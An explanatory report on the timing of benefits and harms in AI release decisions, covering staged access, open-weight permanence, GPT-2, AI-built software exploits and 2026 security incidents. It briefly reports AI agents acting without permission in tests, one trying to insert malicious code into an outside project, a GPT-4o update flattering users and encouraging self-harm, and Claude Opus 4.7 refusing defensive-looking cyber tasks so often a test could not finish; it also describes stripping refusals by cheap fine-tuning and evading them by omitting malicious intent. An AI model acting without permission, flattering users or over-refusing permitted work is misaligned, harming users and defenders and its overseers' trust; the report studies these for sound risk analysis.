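# Unequal speeds of benefit and harm in AI release decisions

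## What a release decision involves

A release decision determines who can use a new AI model, in what form and from what date. The model's developer usually makes this decision, and usually in stages. A company may use a model internally for weeks, give a few partners access, open it to paying customers and much later publish it for anyone to download. People often need months or years to learn what a new model is good for and to rearrange their work around it, while a fraudster or a hacker may need only days to misuse it. This difference between how soon a release's benefits and harms arrive is its timing asymmetry. Much of the case for releasing models gradually depends on it.

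### Weights and who holds them

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's weights, a very long list of numbers, determine the output. Training sets these numbers, and for leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Anyone who obtains the trained weights can run the model without paying to train it again.

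Developers let outsiders use a model in two basic ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send it requests through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests) without receiving the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data.

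NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, lists three consequences of publishing weights. Outsiders can adapt the model to purposes its developer never planned for. The developer can no longer control or see what users do with it. Users can also run the model on their own or rented machines without sharing any data, which is useful to criminals as well as to hospitals with confidential records.

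### The steps of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options between secrecy and full publication by how much access each gives outsiders and how much control it leaves the developer. Six steps matter most for timing.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | All use on its own machines | Everything, barring theft of the weights |
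| Selected partners | Named organisations under contract | Requests, if partners work through its servers; otherwise what partners report | Hosted access at once; a partner's copy only through the contract |
| Limited public access | A capped or screened group, through a hosted service | Requests and outputs | Access, for one user or for all |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Requests and outputs, but little of what follows from them | Access, features and model version; not the outputs users already have |
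| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who train the model further on their own examples | The examples, and use of the altered model | The altered model, which stays on its servers |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing once a copy runs elsewhere | Its own download page; not the copies |

Partner access varies the most in how much control it leaves the developer. In 2026 the US company Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns and offered it to selected organisations. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the decision to withhold it from the public as an example of a strict release limit. A partner that holds the weights is harder to supervise than one that sends requests to a server. Solaiman calls restricted downloads unreliable as a technical barrier, because researchers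 share within their own circles and the developer cannot fully monitor who passes files on.

A hosted stage can also end earlier than the developer planned. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, started with a hosted version and meant to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

General hosted access reaches the most people but leaves the provider with a full set of controls. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these as monitoring use, capping the number of requests, spotting anomalies, cutting off users, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, note that a provider can combine partial measures to fit the threat without cutting off every customer. For example, it might filter outputs to stop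 the spread of dangerous biological designs, or slow the model's output to limit the volume of misinformation.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, raises the risk because it can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed such protections from a hosted model through the provider's own fine-tuning service. They point out that the provider can detect this kind of attack and revoke the result, though detection requires someone to check for it.

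Zhang counts a model as open once the public can download it, since the provider's controls don't work on a copy on someone else's machine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. Even after release, not everyone can run the model right away. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Well-funded users, whether their purposes are good or bad, can run the biggest models first, and others follow as they rent computing power or make smaller versions.

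### Hold, rollback and recall

A hold keeps a finished model, or its weights, unreleased for a time. A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version, or withdraws it from a hosted service. A recall removes a model from use everywhere, including by people who already have a copy. While every copy is on the provider's servers, withdrawing the model also recalls it. Once outsiders have the weights, the provider can still roll back its own service, but the outsiders' copies keep working.

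The EU AI Act's *Article 3* distinguishes a recall from a withdrawal. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system already supplied to its users, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal is a measure to keep a system still in the supply chain off the market. Because a recall is defined by its aim, a developer that asked every downloader to delete an open-weight model would arguably be carrying out a recall under the Act even if most copies survived.

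### Four meanings of fast and slow

A harm can be fast or slow in four separate respects, and so, for the most part, can a benefit.

- *Time to onset* is the interval between a release and the first effect that results from it.
- *Rate of accumulation* is how much harm or benefit each further day adds.
- *Detection delay* is the time between the start of a harm and the moment someone able to act learns of it.
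- *Time to reverse* is the time from that moment until the harm has stopped and its effects are gone. For some harms that point never comes.

Suppose a hosted model enables 50 frauds a day from the day of release. If the provider takes four days to notice and one more to block the users responsible, the total is 250 frauds. If it takes 60 days to notice and still one more to block them, the total is 3,050, and the detection delay accounts for the whole difference. Blocking the users stops new frauds but does not return the victims' money, so fully reversing the harm takes longer than the one day counted here.

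Time to onset determines what a trial can reveal, although it plays no part in that calculation. A monitoring window is a period of limited access during which the developer looks for harm before widening access. A two-week window will not reveal a harm that begins in the third month.

Harms that appear quickly are sometimes easy to stop. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users bombarded Tay with offensive phrases, and it began to post offensive messages of its own. Microsoft removed it and apologised. Because Microsoft ran the bot itself, removing it stopped the messages.

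Slow harms can be permanent. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes a hypothetical political group that uses convincing fake media to win power, then uses that power to control what the public hears and to weaken every effort at correction. A short trial would give no warning of this harm. It might take years to recognize, and by then the people who could have reversed it would have lost the means to do so.

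### The argument for widening access gradually

The reasoning in favour of gradual release has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Some harms come within days of a release.
2. Most benefits come slowly, as people learn to use the model.
3. Some releases are permanent, because nobody can retrieve every copy of published weights.
4. Waiting yields information about a model's dangers, or protection against them.
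5. Waiting delays the people who would use the model to do harm.
6. Therefore developers should widen access only as fast as someone can detect harm and stop it.

Delaying a model's release helps only if something changes during the delay. Testers might find a flaw, software makers might repair weaknesses the model could exploit, or a platform might develop a way to recognise machine-written spam. If a developer withholds a model for three months and nothing else changes, every harm and benefit arrives three months later, in the same order and amounts. A difference in how quickly harms and benefits arrive is therefore not enough to justify a delay. Ovadya and Whittlestone defend delay as a way to slow the spread of a technology long enough for society to build defences.

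How much a developer learns by delaying a release depends on the kind of delay. NTIA observes that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model may appear only after its release, because most research on what models can do uses models that are already released. Withholding a model from everyone therefore produces less evidence than a developer might hope. Staged release attempts to address this problem by widening access in steps. The developer lets a small group put the model to real use, observes what happens, and decides at each step whether to widen access further.

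Developers have more reason to wait because they cannot undo the release of a model's weights. A developer who withholds weights in January can still publish them in June. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open because useful information may arrive later, so waiting has no option value if no such information is coming.

The claim about delaying wrongdoers holds only if no other model or route would give them much the same capability. The two claims about speed are generalisations with clear exceptions. A security team may find and fix a serious flaw on the first day it has a model. O'Brien and colleagues mention harms that develop slowly, such as the weakening of critical industries after job losses.

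### GPT-2, the first staged release

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, put much of this reasoning into practice in 2019. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of eight million web pages that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The model came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and larger versions wrote more convincingly. OpenAI published only the smallest. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

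The version with 355 million weights followed in May and the one with 774 million in August. OpenAI published the largest on 5 November 2019, 264 days after the announcement. The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) the same day.

During the hold, four university research groups studied the model as partners. OpenAI gave partners a copy under a non-commercial agreement, a secure interface for sampling the larger versions, or both. The agreement required partners to send an update every four weeks and to provide manuscripts for safety review 30 days before submitting them to a publisher. It lapsed at the end of the evaluation period. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and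 6.91 for the largest. In November, OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest version. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute found that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four ideologies.

The wait produced information, some reassuring and some not, but less protection. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it had ready in November caught about 95% of the largest model's output. OpenAI judged that too low for the detector to be used on its own, but still released the weights.

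The monitoring had gaps too. OpenAI's staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no working code and no large-scale abuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and other skilled groups are much harder to observe. And because OpenAI released each version as downloadable weights, it could not see how people used them. It could withhold the next version, and said in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might lead it to do so, but it could not recall versions it had already released.

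The benefits came gradually, consistent with the argument, and many came from the smaller versions. By July a developer had built a tool that completes programmers' code, and others produced writing aids and grammar correction tools. The record shows no sign that withholding the 1.5-billion-parameter version slowed such projects much, although it would not include projects that nobody started.

The weak point in OpenAI's decision to withhold the largest version of GPT-2 was that others could build substitutes. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica of the largest version but dropped the idea after talking with other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University released a similar model that month, partly to prove that it could be done, more than two months before OpenAI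 released its own.

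## How quickly harms and benefits have arrived

The first two premises of the argument for gradual release are that some harms come within days and that most benefits come slowly. Software security offers the best test of the first premise, because the people involved record when a software maker publishes a fix, when attackers first use the flaw, and when the owners of affected machines install the fix.

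### From a published fix to a working attack

A published fix reveals the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what was wrong. Each machine stays vulnerable during the patch gap, the time between the fix's publication and its installation on that machine.

Working backwards from a fix used to take scarce expertise, which gave everyone else time to update. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant studied 25 flaws that attackers exploited after a fix was out, and 16 of them had taken a month or more to exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite both figures as the background to a study that they ran at Anthropic and published in June. ("N-day" is the trade's name for a flaw that is already public but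 that some machines still have.)

In one test, six Anthropic models each received 18 security fixes to the Firefox browser, without internet access. For each fix, a model first had to show it could trigger the flaw, then build a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run an attacker's code. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public, triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It finished its first working exploit in just under an hour and its eighth after about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 built two exploits, two older models built one each, and the other two models built none.

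Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically. Even so, fixes took a median of 19 days to get from Mozilla's public code to users in a release. The first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the fixed version came out.

Windows is harder to study because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview still built exploits for eight of 21 Windows flaws, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a customer's machines, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, yet the model triggered 13 of those 14. Companies that use such ratings to decide which flaws to fix first may therefore fix them in the wrong order.

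Xiao and colleagues ran the Firefox test on one component, outside the full browser, which is an important limit. They also point out that a real attacker must find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

By autumn an attacker no longer needed a restricted model for this work, and a second study had attempted it on the whole browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The model attacked the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only the information available on each release date. It compromised all six. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. If a user merely visited a web page, the attacker could read files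 on the user's computer.

Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including the test environment. It spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser without success. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

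Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but most organisations repair their systems much more slowly. Xiao and colleagues put the usual time for enterprise software at many weeks or months, and it is about 63 days in data from the security company Edgescan. A company that installs a fix on day 63 is exposed for 33 days if attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, and for 61 days, almost twice as long, if they need only two.

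There are good reasons for the delay. The blogger at jyn.dev argued in September 2026 that deploying fixes is harder than finding flaws, because critical systems often need someone on site or a careful rollout that avoids downtime. Fixes can also break things. *Black October 2026* (2026), a German blog post by Grams IT, argues that Microsoft's recent updates are so faulty that faster patching is the wrong remedy for Windows.

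The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (reported by Pogorelec, 2026, in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

All these timings run from the publication of a fix or a flaw, but the first premise is about the time from a model's release. For that interval, the laboratory studies can show only what attackers could do, while the autumn of 2026 provides some evidence of what they did.

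### Black October

Security specialists called October 2026 "Black October" after a rush of serious flaws and break-ins. According to Grams IT, the name took hold on 22 October, when a social media account listed ten incidents from the previous 48 hours. Lists of these incidents mixed several kinds of event.

Much of the alarm came from defenders' own announcements. Lake (2026) reported in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that researchers using AI models had found two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly seven in ten websites. Each flaw was about ten years old. Other incidents were mistakes. An Indian company that verifies websites' identities had issued eight certificates with keys weak enough for outsiders to reconstruct, and browser makers blocked them.

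A few cases involved AI systems that acted without permission during tests or internal work. In one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an outside software project. This happened in July, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, but was publicized in October. Such cases also fall outside the timing argument, since limits on public access would not have prevented them.

Grams IT ranks an attack through a backup service run by the company ConnectWise as the most serious real attack of the month. Attackers used the service's credentials to try to enter Microsoft accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute. The security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised accounts among its own customers, and nobody has published a full count. Microsoft attributed the attack to a Chinese group that uses ARTEX, an AI system built for testing defences.

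The PHP flaws moved from disclosure to attack within days, although the early reports conflict.

| Date (October 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | First attempts to use the flaws, four days before the fixes |
| 21 | PHP's maintainers publish fixes; CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says it has seen no exploitation |
| 26 | CISA lists the flaws as exploited and gives federal agencies three days to repair them |
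| 28 | Reports of 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a US government-linked network |

The first date comes from *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), which also described mass activity soon after the fixes. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) noted that earlier warnings had been slow to come true, and SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, suggests the same. Both accounts could be right if most of the early activity was unsuccessful probing. The breach was serious. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) linked the attackers to China and counted targets in four countries. CISA confirmed exploitation nine days after the first known attempt, which gives an idea of the detection delay even for a flaw that the whole industry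 was watching.

One can estimate how much of the wave consisted of attacks by comparing the number of flaws that people published with the number that attackers used. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, made this comparison for Talos, Cisco's security research arm, and Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, added the October figures. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported the counts that Google's own analysts published in September. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) has the latest tally of CISA's list of exploited flaws.

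| Count | Flaws published | Flaws that attackers used |
|---|---|---|
| Dontje, all software, change over a year | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Dontje, Microsoft, September 2026 | 975 | 3 |
| Hinton, Microsoft, October 2026 | 1,415 | 1 |
| Greig, all software, 2026 | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| KBY Technologies, CISA's list | Not counted | 324 by 27 November, against 224 in 2025 |

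Disclosure grew much faster than exploitation. By Dontje's figures, the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell by about a third. Microsoft had published about 100 advisories a month before June. Talos attributes the jump to AI models, including Mythos, working through decades of old code, and expects the numbers to fall once the models have cleared the backlog. October's surge was therefore mostly defenders disclosing flaws. Grams IT also concludes that the volume of flaws that month was exceptional but the level of attacks was ordinary.

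The year as a whole may be worse than ordinary. If Google's count of exploited flaws continued at the same pace, it would reach about 210 for 2026, two-thirds more than in 2025. The analysts attribute the rise to attackers quickly developing ways to exploit high-risk flaws, which fits the laboratory results. The counts may also understate the harm, because CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack, and a flaw used against a thousand companies appears once. Disclosure also helps attackers, who learn from each announcement where to look. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) blames the wave on AI both finding flaws and helping hackers exploit them.

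The evidence linking these attacks to open-weight models is thin. Most of the rise that Google counted came before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so that model cannot explain it. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a ransomware operation against an estimated 62 organisations, in which a person approved each step. The criminals rented access to commercial models through OpenRouter, a hosted service that offers both closed and open-weight models, so this does not show which kind they used. Investigators learned of the operation because the criminals had left their records exposed online. Someone who ran an open-weight model on private machines and kept those records secure would leave less to find, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

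### Lambert's claim about an open-weight Mythos

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which had since reached about the same level. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert conceded that a Mythos release would have increased cybersecurity incidents, but he expected it to accelerate existing trouble rather than cause a sudden break.

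The criticism was aimed at warnings made in April, three of which Lambert (2026) quotes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe", and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Some critics replied that the AI safety community had never forecast a true disaster. Lambert answered that how people hear a warning matters as well as its wording.

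In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They judged that the model significantly increased what malicious people could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it gains if customers distrust open-weight models. The blogger at jyn.dev mentions this motive but still agrees with Anthropic.

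On 30 October, after the PHP flaws and Epoch's Firefox study, Lambert published a partial revision. Lambert largely stood by the claim but was now "nervous" about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive, forced change coming in how the industry maintains software. Lambert gave more credit to those who had described a new era of instability in measured terms. Lambert also thought the Firefox exploit showed how many conditions must be met before harm occurs, since an attacker still has to bring victims to the malicious page.

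Lambert's evidence fits the forecast of an acceleration better than that of a disaster. Exploited flaws rose by between a third and two-thirds, depending on the count, and the internet kept working. But the lack of a disaster in September does not show that an open release of Mythos in April would have been harmless. In between, selected defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, by Anthropic's count. Defenders had therefore begun repairing systems before attackers had GLM-5.3, and an open release in April would have given attackers Mythos before those repairs. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models usually trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks, and public weights in April would have removed that delay. A month is also a short time to judge by, because official lists are slow to catch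 up with attacks.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. An attacker with a capable model can produce a working exploit within hours or days. But months after such a model became available to download, nobody had shown that it had caused widespread harm.

### Why benefits take longer

In drug development, how soon a benefit arrives may depend little on the AI model. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. The company says this work took about 18 months and produced a candidate in early 2021. The first patient in the final stage of trials received a dose on 9 September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would bring the time spent on testing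 to about nine years. A better model could greatly shorten the design stage, but patients would still wait for most of the testing period, because doctors have to give the drug to people and see what happens to them.

Economy-wide statistics also show little sign yet of people getting more done with AI models, which is the benefit that release decisions are meant to protect. Almost four years after ChatGPT made AI models widely available, the economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of rising share prices. Those figures measure spending on AI and the wealth of people who own shares in it, rather than gains from using the models.

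*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how slowly factories benefited from electric power. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. This required rebuilding the factory, which few owners did before the old one wore out.

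An organisation that adopts an AI model faces versions of the same three tasks. It must integrate the model by connecting it to the organisation's records, deciding what it may do and arranging for people to check its work. It must train employees, who need practice to learn where the model is reliable. It must also make complementary investments in new procedures, software and equipment, without which the model adds little. For example, a law firm that can draft contracts in minutes saves little time if a partner still takes a week to review each one.

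These costs also distort the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, showed that firms adopting a new general-purpose technology put much effort into reorganising, which national accounts mostly fail to record as investment. Productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later, when the unrecorded investment raises output. Furman's small figures are what one would expect whether or not large benefits were on their way.

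Defenders in software security face the same problem. A model can find a flaw in an afternoon, but the benefit arrives only after thousands of organisations have tested and installed the fix. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit without speeding up the defence. Yang thinks this could be temporary, since AI might in future apply fixes automatically without interrupting a website.

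### Quick benefits and slow harms

Some benefits arrive within weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations after teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. That gain exceeds a typical year's progress and would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Because the trial assigned access at random, the tutor is a credible cause of the gain, which was largest among stronger pupils.

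Two other randomised trials from the same year were less encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee where pupils could use an AI tutor alongside Khan Academy's online exercises. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the small gains resembled those from the exercises alone. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same course at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. In education, then, either a benefit or a harm can appear within a single term. The quick result in Sierra Leone also depended on teachers, who led the sessions themselves and had fitted the tool into their lessons.

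Benefits can also arrive quickly in workplaces when the model fits into an existing job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company added an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained the most. The company did not have to redesign the work, because the suggestions appeared in software its staff already used.

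Slow harms such as emotional dependence are harder to study, because researchers must follow people for a long time and separate the model's effect from everything else in their lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 adults who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it, and they socialised less with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link may exist because lonely people talked more. Four weeks is also too short to tell whether a habit becomes a lasting dependence.

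The evidence on loss of skill is more concrete. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system to help spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

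If the loss is real, a developer would have trouble noticing it, because doctors would perform as well as usual or better while using the AI system, and the decline would appear only when they worked alone. The loss would also complicate the usual remedy of withdrawing the system, because a hospital's patients would then depend on doctors who had become worse at working without it.

### Where harms outrun benefits

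Software security is the clearest case of fast harm and slow benefit. An attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched machine, while the benefit of a fix depends on every owner installing it. The gap in speed is smaller for products such as Firefox, whose maker can update most users in about a week, and larger for hospitals, power companies and other organisations that cannot easily restart their machines. Even here, there is stronger evidence of a rapid rise in what attackers can do than of a rapid rise in damage.

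Medicine and economy-wide productivity support the second premise, that most benefits come slowly, but they don't show whether harms come quickly. Tutoring supports neither premise, because good and bad results have both appeared within a term. With companion chatbots, benefits may come before harms, since a lonely user can feel better after the first conversation and any dependence would take months to form.

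A single release of a general-purpose model may help an attacker within a week, a pupil within a term and a patient in ten years, and it may weaken doctors' skills sometime in between. A developer who widens access slowly to catch misuse by attackers will also delay the help to pupils, have little influence on when patients benefit and probably miss the decline in doctors' skills.

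## Why published weights cannot be taken back

A developer that underestimates how soon harms will arrive can correct the mistake while the model runs only on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, it loses most of its ways to do so. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The published files cannot be recalled, but the harm they can do may still shrink with time.

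### What the developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control the copies or see how people use them. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI cannot tell from that number what anyone does with the model.

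A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to fix every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Someone who is misusing the model has a reason to keep the flawed version, unlike the owner of a vulnerable computer, who has a reason to install a fix, even if slowly.

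Finally, the developer can no longer rely on refusals. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many hosted services add separate filters that check requests and answers. Someone who runs the weights at home can leave out the filters and remove the refusals with some fine-tuning that rewards the model for answering instead of declining. This is cheap because the knowledge is already in the model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, puts the cost for that model at about $1,200. Many people don't need to pay even that. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of text models online with their safeguards already disabled.

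Well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened them, and standard tests often failed to reveal it.

### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted them within hours. The team had skipped toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or violent text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* relayed a news report in which an employee said Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. Slashdot dates the release to a Tuesday, but OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* dates it to the Monday. The team apologized publicly on Tuesday 16 April, in a statement reproduced by Android Authority.

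By then the model had spread. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, the two sites from which Microsoft had removed it. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had already put it on its own service and later published its own toxicity results.

The failed withdrawal of WizardLM-2 probably did little damage. The model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, whose weights Mistral had already published, and the missed test concerned offensive text, not dangerous abilities. But after only a few hours online, its developers could no longer withdraw it, and people would have more reason to save a copy of a model with more dangerous abilities.

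### How well GLM-5.2's refusals worked

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to its subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its cyber abilities roughly matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released in February.

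For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers, as any other downloader would. Testers sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past refusals. The testers then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model must build the most powerful attack it can against a flawed version of the engine that runs web code in Chrome. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. An attacker could therefore get help by giving the model a task without stating a malicious purpose.

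In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American models that CAISI tested.

The non-profit SaferAI reached a harsher result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's and CAISI's cyber findings conflict less than they seem to if SaferAI's tasks were more like CAISI's exploit-building tasks than like CAISI's openly malicious requests.

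Frequent refusal also hinders defenders, who send many of the same requests as attackers when testing a company's own systems. Both organisations tested the model as Z.ai had trained it, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals entirely, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse.

### Permanent copies and lasting danger

A copy of a model can last indefinitely, but the danger from it can fall over time. GPT-2's weights are still free to download, but nobody would now choose it to write fake news, because far better models are also free. The danger can also fall because defences improve. A model that can exploit a particular software flaw becomes less useful for that purpose as owners of affected systems install the fix, although it may still find new flaws. Defences against biological threats improve more slowly, because a new vaccine has to be tested in trials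 and manufactured.

Newer models also displace older ones. Two months after GLM-5.2 appeared, an attacker had reason to prefer GLM-5.3. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, GLM-5.2 in none, and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. The newer release makes the old copy less important but doesn't make anyone safer, because attackers can now use a more capable model whose weights are just as permanent.

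In some cases, the danger has not faded. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. These generators can cause this harm without matching the newest models, and no software update protects the victims. An old model can become more dangerous if people find better ways to fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or run it on cheaper hardware.

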